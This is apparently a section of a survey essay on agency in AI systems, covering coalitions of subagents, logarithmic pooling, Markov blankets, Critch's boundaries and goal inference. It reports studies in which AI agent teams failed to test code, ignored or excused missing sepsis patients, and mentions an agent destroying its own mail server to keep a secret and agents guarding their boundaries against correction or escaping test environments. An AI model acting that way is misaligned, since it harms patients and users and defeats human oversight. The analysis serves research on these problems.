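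The result supports Levin's claim that electrical signals matter, but it doesn't require talk of goals. Chernet and Levin traced part of the effect to the way voltage changes the transport of a molecule that slows cell division, which is an explanation from the design stance. This is compatible with Levin's view that experiments should decide how much agency to attribute to a system, by showing which description best helps researchers predict and control it. The description in terms of goals was useful if it led researchers to try changing the voltage.

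Levin's measure is of how far an agent's goals reach, not whether they are good. It also shows how an agent can fail at one level and succeed at another. For example, a tumour that kills its host may have been doing well as a population of cells until then.

### Coalitions that their members can trust

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who left OpenAI to work independently, wants a "scale-free" theory of agency, one that applies equally to parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries. He thinks such a theory must allow for conflict inside an agent, because the biggest obstacle to one goal is often another goal.

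Expected utility theory already has an account of how agents combine. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group and all its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

Ngo's objection involves two people, Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible and value every extra slice as much as the last. If the group gives one person's utility more weight, that person gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the group doesn't care how they divide the cake, so the smallest advantage to one person could give that person all of it. The group doesn't value a fair division in either case. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake, but a group that maximises expected utility can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results,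 and whoever loses has a reason to back out.

Critics reply that a weighted sum can leave both better off. Suppose the pair have $100 to spend. Cakes will cost $10 for one of them and $20 for the other, and neither knows yet who will have the lower price. If they split the money, each gets 3.75 cakes on average. If they spend it all on whoever has the lower price, each gets an average of five. Ngo answers that this rewards both of them for lying about their prices and gives the loser a reason to break the agreement once the prices are known. The critics' argument works if the two can commit to the agreement and check each other's claims, which is often the hard part of forming a group.

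Ngo therefore suggests that members should agree on a procedure in which each does best by taking part honestly. For example, one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. For a whole mind, Ngo combines several procedures. A prediction market among the subagents would set the mind's beliefs, much as traders set prices in logical induction. An auction would choose its actions, as in the theory of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer. A vote would set its values, because no later event shows which values were correct, so a market would have no outcome to pay out on.

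The market's prices would then be the superagent's beliefs and the vote's result would be its goals, which would meet Kulveit's first and third requirements. But Ngo has only conjectured that bargaining between ordinary utility maximisers would lead to such an arrangement, and describes the work as tentative.

### Members as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) works out a simpler model in full. It represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. As in active inference, the same distribution describes both what the agent expects and what it wants. Lee and colleagues chose the logarithm because developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of training text.

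If the members' distributions are $P_1, \dots, P_n$ and their weights $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_n$ add up to 1, the group's distribution is

$$P(o) = \frac{P_1(o)^{\beta_1} \times P_2(o)^{\beta_2} \times \cdots \times P_n(o)^{\beta_n}}{Z}$$

Dividing by the number $Z$ makes the group's probabilities add up to 1. The whole method is called logarithmic pooling, and it is equivalent to averaging the members' utilities and turning the result back into probabilities. Logarithmic pooling suits neural networks because many of them add up scores for each possible output before converting the totals into probabilities, and adding scores has the same effect as multiplying probabilities.

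A member gains from joining a group if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. For example, suppose two housemates usually stay in for the evening. The first sometimes goes to see a film and almost never goes to a concert, and the second does the reverse. The probabilities in this example follow a pattern that Lee and colleagues use in one of their proofs.

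| | First housemate alone | Second housemate alone | Logarithmic pool | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 | 0.899 |
| See a film | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |
| Go to a concert | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |
| Expected utility for each housemate | −0.333 | −0.333 | −0.204 | −0.561 |

With equal weights, the pool multiplies the two probabilities for each outcome and takes the square root. This gives 0.899 for staying in and 0.01 for each outing. Dividing these by their total, 0.919, gives the figures in the table. Each housemate's objection to the other's outing makes both outings rarer, so staying in becomes almost certain and both housemates gain.

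Lee and colleagues prove that all members can gain only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With two outcomes, the pool's probabilities always lie between those of its members. If one housemate stays in 90% of the time and the other 60%, and the only alternative is going out, the pool stays in about 79% of the time, which is better for the second housemate but worse for the first. If one usually stays in and the other usually goes out, both are worse off.

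They also prove that a simple average of the members' probabilities can never benefit some members without harming others. Averaging is like drawing lots to decide who chooses, so the first housemate sometimes has to go to a concert they strongly dislike. Even under logarithmic pooling, some groups have no set of weights that makes everyone better off.

This definition of gaining is rather odd. The first housemate's utility would be highest, at about −0.106, if they stayed in every night, which they could do without joining anyone. They gain from the pool largely because it makes the evening more predictable. In the model, an agent's own occasional trips to the cinema count as losses, though they might be part of what the agent wants.

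The model does well on Kulveit's first requirement, since pooling a group of distributions gives another distribution. If we replace a member with subagents whose pooled distribution matches the member's, the larger group's distribution stays the same. The model also allows one kind of conflict between levels, in which a member gains from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. For example, a person might benefit from joining a hard-working team while the part of them that wants sleep is worse off. But the members can't bargain, bluff or vote insincerely as the second judge did, so the model leaves out the conflicts that Ngo's proposal was meant to explain.

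It also doesn't identify which subagents a network contains. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different subagents, in endless ways. Being able to split a distribution this way is therefore no evidence that the parts are agents. One reader of *Hierarchical Agency* argued similarly that one can model a person's mind as a group of agents, but that doing so isn't very useful. By Kulveit's definition, the parts count as subagents only if treating them as agents helps us predict something.

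Lee and colleagues suggest applying the theory to the "Waluigi effect", reported by some users of language models, in which training a model to be helpful makes it easier to bring out a hostile persona. The effect is named after the villainous counterpart of the video game character Luigi. Suppose training gives a helpful persona more weight while keeping the model's overall behaviour almost the same. In the theory, either similar personas must lose weight or a persona that opposes the helpful one must gain it. This follows quite directly from the assumption that overall behaviour hardly changes, and the paper doesn't test it on a trained model.

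### Teams of AI agents

AI designers now build groups of agents, so researchers can compare a group with a single agent that uses the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues made this comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In their first task, a single agent or a team had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this task if missed. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The agents were asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

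The agents can't meet both the safety target and the cost target, so they have to choose between them. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and catching 95% of the sepsis cases means treating at least 27 patients, which costs at least $1,445 per patient on average. In the team, a project manager agent divided the work into eight parts, and eight coding agents each did one part and couldn't message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

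Teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable model, caught a share of the sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. How a model behaves alone, or even in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to how its copies will behave in a different team.

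The transcripts suggest that the team's sepsis programs resulted from what Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients. If they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, excuse it or treat it as another agent's job. Someone who saw only the programs might instead conclude that the team cared more about money than a single agent did.

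To see how much this mattered, the researchers had a language model record whether any agent in each run had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Averaged across models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. This result is a correlation, and it relies on a model's reading of the transcripts. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

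Several obvious remedies didn't reliably work, including a group chat, having agents review each other's code, and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. It helped more to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and let that coder change any file, which raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. When the project manager also wrote a safety specification before dividing the work, the increase was 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable remedy in both tasks.

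Those agents all had the same task, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent in a team a different person to serve. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers waiting to merge their code before a deadline, patients seeking appointments at a full clinic, and groups sharing a food order or booking.

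| | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code: value of merged work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The agents in these teams could message each other. In the shared orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured an individual's request about twice as often as a team did.

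The causes varied between the two settings. In the budget setting, many agents never did anything, especially in larger teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams of four or eight Claude agents did better than the coordinator once they had a leader told to rank jobs by value. In the shared orders, letting only a leader make the final purchase made almost no difference. The agent making the purchase had usually been sent the request, but often the request hadn't yet appeared in its working text. Of the failed Opus 5 episodes, 46% succeeded when rerun without changes, and 73% succeeded when rerun with the purchase blocked until the agent had read its messages.

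More communication didn't always help either. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time when the agents could share only patient notes and the calendar, but 70% when they could also message each other. With three more instructions, including one not to send urgent patients elsewhere, the Opus 5 team reached 95% and overtook the coordinator. The coordinator didn't receive these instructions, so the result shows that a team can do well, but not that it is better than one agent.

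Copies of the same model can also fail by being too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents with the same information had to decide where to send their requests, and each group could complete up to eight jobs. For a model called Sol, giving each agent in a group a different number raised the average from 6.0 completed jobs to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to about 5.1. Sol agents chose the main option almost equally often overall in both cases, but when their numbers differed, the count choosing it varied less from group to group. These agents needed to make different choices, unlike two identical robots that benefit from making the same choice when both need to cooperate.

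### Whether only the top level matters

One reader of Kulveit's conversation asked if the key question is just whether the agents at the top of a hierarchy are aligned. Kulveit replied that a superagent need not be more powerful than its subagents. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, for example, is a superagent made up of its members, but a member might easily have more influence on the world than the society does. An agent is "higher" in a nested system if it contains other agents, whether or not it directs them.

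Aligning only the most powerful agent, whatever its level, may not be enough. The sepsis teams are a fair test of this, because the project manager assigned all the work and used the same model that had made safer choices alone. The teams still missed many more patients. Having coders report safety concerns to the manager, who would then decide what to do, wasn't enough either. This is unsurprising if the coders seldom tested the whole program, since they couldn't report problems they hadn't noticed.

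It helps to make one agent responsible for the whole system. In the remedy that worked best, this agent was itself one of the eight coders, and it needed the authority to change the others' work. Even when the agent in charge has good goals, there is still the problem of aligning the system's parts, which Demski and Garrabrant call subsystem alignment.

Paliskara and colleagues point out that systems that arise on their own don't always have a team leader. If several people send their agents to edit the same food order, each agent answers to a different person and none is responsible for the order as a whole.

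## Boundaries: what counts as inside an AI system

To say that one agent contains another, or that a particular agent is responsible for a food order, we need to know where each agent ends. An animal's skin is usually a good enough boundary, but a language-model agent has nothing like a skin. Its memory may be a file that other people can edit, and the model it uses for reasoning may be processing thousands of other conversations at the same time.

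### Markov blankets

The best-known mathematical answer comes from statistics. A heating system with four parts can illustrate it. The room is equally likely to be cold or warm. A thermometer reads it correctly 90% of the time. A controller, which has access only to the thermometer, records either "too cold" or "fine", matching the reading 80% of the time. A heater follows the controller's record 90% of the time.

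If someone knows only that the room is cold, the chance that the controller has recorded "too cold" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, compared with 26% if the room is warm. If they also see that the thermometer reads cold and the heater is on, the chance is about 97%, whether the room is cold or warm. The room affects the controller only through the thermometer, so once they know the reading, knowing the room's temperature doesn't help.

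The thermometer and the heater form a Markov blanket for the controller. In general, a set of variables $B$ is a Markov blanket for the variables inside it, $I$, if the variables outside, $O$, give no further information about $I$ to someone who knows $B$:

$$P(I \mid O, B) = P(I \mid B)$$

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988. It is usually used to save work, since anyone estimating a variable can ignore everything outside its blanket. The smallest blanket contains whatever directly influences the variable, whatever the variable directly influences, and anything else that directly influences the things the variable influences. Every variable in a model has a blanket, so having one doesn't make the controller any more of an agent than the thermometer, whose blanket is the room and the controller.

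### From blankets to agents

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a much larger role. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that affect only their near neighbours. He took the eight most strongly connected particles as the inside and identified their blanket. He divided the blanket into sensory particles, which the outside influences, and active particles, which it doesn't. On a plot of the soup, the blanket surrounded the eight particles rather like a cell membrane.

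Friston argued that the inside of such a system will appear to model its surroundings and act on them to preserve itself. This is the free energy principle, which underlies active inference, the theory that people act to make their predictions come true. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, explain free energy as the sum of two terms:

$$F = -\ln p(s,a) + D_{KL}\big[\,q(\varphi \mid r)\;\|\;p(\varphi \mid s,a)\,\big]$$

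Here $s$ and $a$ are the sensory and active states, $r$ the internal states and $\varphi$ the external states. The first term is surprise, which is large when the blanket is in a state improbable for this kind of system. The second measures how far $q$, the estimate of the outside world embodied in the internal states, is from the best available estimate.

Suppose a heating system's model gives warm readings a probability of 95%. A cold reading then has a surprise of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, and a warm one has a surprise of about 0.05. After a cold reading, the system can improve its estimate of the room until the second term of the free energy, the error in that estimate, is zero, but the surprise of 3.0 remains. To reduce the surprise, it has to turn on the heater. In this theory, perception means improving the estimate and action means reducing surprise.

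Kirchhoff and colleagues conclude that we can think of anything with a Markov blanket as at least a rudimentary agent, but they recognise that this covers too much. For example, two pendulum clocks hanging from the same movable beam will synchronise, and the beam is a Markov blanket between them. Each clock's motion carries information about the other's, so by the theory's definition each clock infers the other.

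Kirchhoff and colleagues call this mere active inference and reserve autonomy for systems capable of adaptive active inference. An adaptive system has a model of what different actions would lead to, and it selects the action it expects to lead to the least surprise. For example, an animal that can't swim keeps away from a riverbank without first falling in. A clock could do something comparable only if it could leave its beam and look for a better one. They present this as a statistical version of the enactive account, in which the blanket corresponds to operational closure and adaptive inference corresponds to sense-making.

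Blankets can also contain other blankets. A cell has one, and so do the organ it belongs to, the whole animal, and perhaps the animal together with parts of its surroundings. A collection has a blanket of its own in this sense only if the behaviour of the whole feeds back on the parts and the whole minimises free energy. The simulated groups of active inference agents that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues studied did not always meet the second condition. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* describes an organism as a near-infinite regress of blankets within blankets, whose boundaries are "essentially relative and variable". That fits nested agency well, but it leaves open which blanket belongs to the agent we want to talk about.

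### A boundary on the map

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) argues that Friston and his followers confuse two kinds of Markov blanket. It uses "Pearl blankets" for features of a model, like the contour lines on a map, and "Friston blankets" for what Friston treats as features of the world, like the rivers that the map shows. The paper says that the success of Pearl blankets in statistics is no evidence for Friston blankets.

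One of their examples is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer and the leg kicks, but the patient could also kick on purpose. The hammer and the brain's command both act on the same neurons in the spine, which puts the hammer in the command's Markov blanket. Suppose the patient gives the command one time in ten, the doctor strikes half the time, and the neurons fire if either happens. If they fire without a blow, the patient must have given the command, but if they fire after one, the chance of a command is only one in ten. Anyone estimating whether the patient gave the command therefore needs to know whether the hammer struck, but nobody would say that the hammer is part of the patient's surface.

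A more detailed model that treated the tendon and the muscle as separate variables would have different blankets. The modeller's choices also mattered in the primordial soup simulation. Friston chose eight particles as the inside and traced their connections through electrochemical forces, ignoring the other forces. The philosopher Marco Facchin adds that the method is circular, because the modeller has to choose what is inside before looking for its blanket.

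Bruineberg and colleagues also object that the theory applies to far too many things, including some that few people would call cognitive systems. Other researchers have used it to describe the Earth's climate and chemical reactions involving enzymes. In 2020, Bruineberg, Manuel Baltieri and a colleague showed that it also fits the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine.

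Friston replied that blankets do model the real boundaries of living things. He agreed that no blanket is privileged, but denied that this makes the choice arbitrary, since a system may have many real divisions. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) suggest a continuum between blankets as mere tools and blankets as real boundaries. Bruineberg and colleagues are sympathetic to a continuum, but still ask anyone who claims a blanket is real to explain how the model corresponds to the world. Friston's reply doesn't explain this, and if a system has many real divisions, we still need a reason to call one of them the edge of the agent.

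Researchers also disagree about how common blankets are. Miguel Aguilera and Christopher Buckley argue that the conditions for a Friston blanket are so specific that few natural systems are likely to meet them. *On Bayesian mechanics* replies that in a very general class of systems, the probability of finding a blanket approaches one as the system gets larger, so essentially all physical systems have them. This may answer Aguilera and Buckley's objection, but it strengthens the complaint about the Watt governor, because if everything has a blanket, having one can't be what makes something an agent.

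Memory seems to pose a more damaging problem. Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl point out that a Friston blanket separates inside from outside at a single moment, in a system that has settled into a steady state. The inside then can't hold any information about the outside that isn't also in the blanket at that moment. But a dog asleep indoors may still remember where it buried a bone in the garden. Its brain holds information about the garden that its present sensations and movements don't, so those sensations and movements are not a Markov blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues note that the theory can allow for memory by dropping the steady state, at least temporarily, but the definition of the blanket depends on it.

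The boundaries of organisms aren't very stable either. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) objects that organisms continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, and concludes that no organism has a stable Markov blanket. Enactivists would expect this, since they hold that an organism is an individual because it rebuilds its boundaries.

### Measuring the leaks

The AI researcher Andrew Critch offers a definition that avoids some of these problems. Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) divides the world at each time $t$ into the environment $E_t$, the interior or "viscera" $V_t$, and a boundary with two parts. The interior mainly controls the active part, $A_t$, and the environment mainly controls the passive part, $P_t$. Critch expects real boundaries to leak, and measures the leaks in each direction:

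$$\text{Infiltration} = \operatorname{Agg}_t \; \mathrm{Mut}\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfiltration} = \operatorname{Agg}_t \; \mathrm{Mut}\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

$\mathrm{Mut}$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another, given whatever follows the vertical bar. $\operatorname{Agg}$ combines the results over time, for example by averaging them. Infiltration is therefore the environment's influence on the system's next state that bypasses the passive boundary. Exfiltration is the interior's influence on the outside that bypasses the active boundary.

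Suppose we count an AI agent's notes as part of its interior. Someone tosses a coin and sets a yes-or-no entry in the notes to match the result, without sending the agent a message. This adds one bit of infiltration. If the entry fails to match the toss one time in ten, the edit adds only about 0.53 bits. An engineer who reads the notes directly, without asking the agent what they contain, causes exfiltration.

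Critch avoids the problem of the dog's memory by comparing the system's next state with the environment's present state, given what was already inside the system. A moment from now, the dog's brain will still contain the location of the bone, but that information will come from the brain's present state, not from the garden.

A living system in Critch's sense must have low leakage, and its boundary and interior must also carry out a decision-making process that keeps the whole arrangement going, including the process itself. An observer can describe this process as a rule that maps the interior and boundary at one moment to the interior and active boundary at the next. The rule ignores the environment, so it can describe the process perfectly only if infiltration is zero.

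This lets Critch distinguish a crossing from a violation. Two single-celled organisms may open their membranes to exchange DNA. Information and material then cross both boundaries, but if each cell opens because of its own decision rule, neither has violated the other's boundary. Critch hopes that respect for boundaries in this sense could help with several AI safety problems, such as confining a system to its permitted channels and building one that accepts correction.

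Critch's picture of an organism resembles Friston's, but Critch rejects the idea that organisms minimise surprise. Critch thinks many are better described as satisficing, and that organisms exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers. Garrabrant, whose Cartesian frames also divide an agent from its environment, praised the proposal but doubted that every part of a boundary is either active or passive, since some parts may be controlled by both sides and others by neither. Another reader asked when a baby acquires a boundary, given that it begins inside its mother and becomes independent over many years.

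The measures are also limited because mutual information depends on how likely events are. A locked box and an unlocked box both have zero leakage if nobody ever tries to open them. Similarly, the measured leakage of an AI agent's test environment could be zero for months and then rise on the day the agent looks for a way out. We have to ask what would happen if something tried to cross a boundary to find out how secure it is.

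### The observer's own boundary

All of these methods begin with someone dividing the world into variables. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran and colleagues argue that at least some agents must be individuals whether or not an observer treats them as such. Otherwise the observer, who is also an agent, would need a second observer to make it an individual, the second would need a third, and the explanation would never end. They take this point from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that people give an artifact its identity, while an organism has its own.

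The regress argument succeeds against the view that being an individual always consists in being singled out by another individual. But it shows only that some agents define themselves. People could be individuals in their own right and single out a robot as one, and the regress would stop with the people. To exclude the robot, Barandiaran and colleagues need their separate claim that all agents are "unified in themselves", which the regress doesn't prove.

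The observer and the agent can also be the same system. In *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), Btesh, Bramley and Lagnado argue that a thinker has to represent its own boundary to work out what its actions cause. They conclude that the blanket is "in the eye of the beholder". Daniel Yon and Philip Corlett similarly suggest that people and animals use something like a Markov blanket to model what they can control, and test that model by acting and watching what happens. The model can be wrong. Some people with psychosis believe they control events they have no influence over, or that someone else is moving their limbs. But the model can only be wrong about where the boundary lies if there is some fact about where it lies.

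Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view to Barandiaran's in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. Working from reinforcement learning, they argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, which is a set of prior commitments about what to count. They start from the conditions in *Defining Agency* but split normativity in two, so an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to its inputs.

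Their case about boundaries begins with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of how they act and perceive, or just another object. The computer scientist Nan Jiang gives a similar example in which a learning program uses a neural network to process its observations. We could count the whole network and the program's source of random numbers as the agent. Or we could count only the last few layers and treat the earlier ones as part of the environment, like a pair of glasses. Jiang proved that the choice of boundary changes important quantities, including which behaviour is optimal.

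Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables the causal model includes. Abel and colleagues cite a method for discovering agents in such models, whose inventors say that its results are relative to this choice. Attributing goals also requires a choice about what counts as a goal, since even a broken thermostat that always gives the same setting could have the goal of giving that setting. Similarly, a program that always responds to the same input with the same output is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in the program's rule counts.

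Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't define a reference frame mathematically or prove that agency depends on one, and they leave open how to choose between frames. They mention that one could follow Dennett and prefer the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does.

Another problem is that Abel and colleagues' claims don't establish their conclusion that any measurement of agency depends on a frame. Finding cases in which two frames disagree isn't enough to show this. They say that "nearly all" agents have several plausible boundaries, which leaves room for exceptions, and they claim only that frames disagree about the source of action in some cases. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but in Bohr's example the person's activity gives us a good reason to include the stick or leave it out.

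An enactivist will object that Abel and colleagues have changed the first condition. *Defining Agency* requires a system to produce its own boundary, whereas they require only that a boundary exist. If the system doesn't have to make the boundary, it is unsurprising that the boundary depends on the observer. But the enactive definition also has difficult cases. A spider's web catches the food that keeps the spider alive, and the web falls apart if the spider stops repairing it. Each depends on the other, so by the enactive test the web seems to be part of the spider. Enactivists could accept this, or they could say that only some kinds of dependence count, in which case they too have to choose which kinds.

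The regress doesn't refute Abel and colleagues either, because we can measure a robot's agency relative to a frame of reference without first settling the boundary of whoever chose the frame. Similarly, we can measure a train's speed relative to the ground without knowing how fast the ground is moving through space. The regress is a problem only for the stronger view that observers bring agents into existence by drawing boundaries around them.

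### Four candidates for "the AI"

When people say that "the AI" did something, they may mean the model's weights, one running instance of the model, the character it presents, or the whole system, including its memory and tools. These differ in how long they last and how easy they are to copy.

| | What persists | What someone can copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same numbers, for as long as anyone keeps the file | Everything, exactly |
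| Running instance | The text so far, until someone deletes it | Everything, at any point, so that one conversation can continue in two ways |
| Character | A name, a manner and a set of attitudes, which can outlast both a conversation and a model | The description, though another model may play the part differently |
| Whole system | Notes, instructions and accounts, even if the owner replaces the model | The files, but not sole use of a mailbox or the trust of the people who write to it |

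The weights, or parameters, usually stay fixed while the model runs, and something that never changes is statistically independent of everything else. No blanket is needed to separate them from the world, so the statistical definition doesn't determine whether they are inside the system at this timescale. The weights do change over months of training, and at that timescale we could treat the adjustments from training as the passive boundary and the model's graded answers as the active one.

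A running instance fits the definition almost too well, because the outside world reaches it only as text and it affects the world only through the text it produces. If the boundary is the entire text so far, it forms a perfect Markov blanket, but nothing inside it is independent, because the weights and the text determine all the calculations there. The only exception is any randomness in choosing the next token, and each chosen token becomes part of the text. If the boundary is only the latest piece of text, the earlier text is a memory inside the instance. A Friston blanket then fails for the same reason it did with the dog, but Critch's measure of infiltration can still be zero.

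This blanket surrounds a process rather than a piece of equipment. One chip may work on many conversations at once, and a conversation may move to a different machine between messages. Anyone who drew the boundary around particular chips would enclose parts of many instances and soon lose track of the one they meant to enclose.

Characters are the hardest things to draw a Markov blanket around. A model that writes a dialogue between a detective and a thief produces both from the same weights, in the same calculations and text, so no obvious set of variables belongs to the detective alone. Predicting what the detective will say from the detective's beliefs and goals may still be useful, so a character can pass Dennett's test without having a statistical boundary. Developers can also train a new model to present the same character as the old one, so a character can persist even when all the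 weights change.

The whole system has too many plausible boundaries. If the agent's notes are inside the boundary, an owner who edits them changes the agent directly, bypassing its senses, but if they are outside, the owner has only changed something the agent will later read. Similarly, the AI agent that destroyed its own mail server to keep a secret damaged itself if the server was part of the agent, and damaged its surroundings if not.

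The number of AIs depends on which candidate boundary we use. For example, a company might use one model to play two characters, a tutor and a shop assistant. It keeps a separate file of notes for each of its 300 customers and has 1,000 conversations open. There is one AI if we count sets of weights, two if we count characters, 300 if we count systems with their own memory, and 1,000 if we count running instances. If the company replaces the model overnight and keeps everything else, the original set of weights is gone, but the 300 systems are still there with one part changed.

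None of these counts is wrong, and which one to use depends on the question. An engineer who finds a dangerous tendency in the weights has to worry about all 1,000 conversations. A customer who wants the AI to forget an address needs to know about the notes, because closing the conversation won't erase them. A security team needs to include every tool and account, because a boundary around the model alone would miss the channels it acts through. These cases support Abel and colleagues' view that we need a frame, but not their description of the choice as arbitrary, because some boundaries serve a given purpose much better than others.

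For now, people draw all these boundaries. A developer decides which files the agent can read and which tools it can use, and can change either with a line of code. People would have less control over the boundaries of an agent that could give itself new tools, move its notes where its owner couldn't reach them, or undo other people's changes to its notes. By Critch's definition, such an agent would be closer to a living system, because its own decisions would help keep its boundary intact. It would also be harder to correct, because editing its notes or retraining its model would mean crossing the boundary it was protecting.

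## Goals: how they are attributed to AI systems and measured

Knowing an AI system's boundary doesn't tell us its goals. Under the intentional stance, an observer infers them by asking which goals would make the system's behaviour reasonable. But real agents have limited time and computation, so they sometimes make mistakes by their own standards, and these can look like the pursuit of a different goal. For example, a chess program that gives away its queen may be trying to lose or may have blundered.

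### Telling goals from mistakes

Here are two explanations of a chess program that wins every game.

| What it wants | How it plans | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To win | It always picks the best move for its goal | It wins every game |
| To lose | It always picks the worst move for its goal | It wins every game |

The second explanation sounds absurd, but no game could refute it, because both explanations predict the same move in every position.

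Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. An observer who knows the behaviour $\pi$ has one equation with two unknowns:

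$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour is enough to prove this. More observation wouldn't identify the reward function, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not reliably distinguish a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Reversing the reward function and having the planner reverse it back leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a short instruction to the program, so the explanation with the opposite goal is about as simple as the original.

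Some empty explanations of an agent's behaviour are probably simpler than a sensible one. One is that the agent wants nothing and just behaves as it does. Another is that it wants, at every moment, to do exactly what it is doing. Neither needs much more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible account of a person would also have to include many details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is more complex, because nobody has formally defined what makes an account sensible.

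To infer an agent's goals, the observer has to assume something about those goals or the agent's errors that behaviour alone can't establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A common one in machine learning is that the agent chooses better options more often than worse ones, as in Ortega and Braun's formula when β is positive. This rules out the explanation that the program is trying to lose. But people's errors are often systematic. Under this assumption, someone who puts off the dentist every month for years would seem not to want healthy teeth.

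Resource-rational analysis instead assumes that the mind makes good use of limited computation. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach could explain many biases in principle, but that it would be extremely hard to apply in practice and would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they aren't.

It may also help to look inside the agent. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She might want to win money, or she might want to charm Bob by letting him win. These goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. We could distinguish them by her reasoning. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is high, whereas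 if she wants to charm Bob, she estimates it from his manner and calls because it is low. But this works only if we can identify which part of her reasoning represents her chance of winning, and the parts of brains and neural networks are not labelled.

People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share many normative assumptions. Those assumptions may not suit a machine.

### Tests for having a goal at all

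Between 2018 and 2024, researchers, many of them at DeepMind, tried to turn the intentional stance into a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two ways to explain a system's behaviour. A "device" explanation gives a rule for reacting to each input. An "agent" explanation gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for it. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

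$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agent explanations, and $M_d$ is the same for the device explanations.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. Each possible device rule determined the next move based on the previous move and the contents of the square ahead.

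| How the triangle moved | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles, for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
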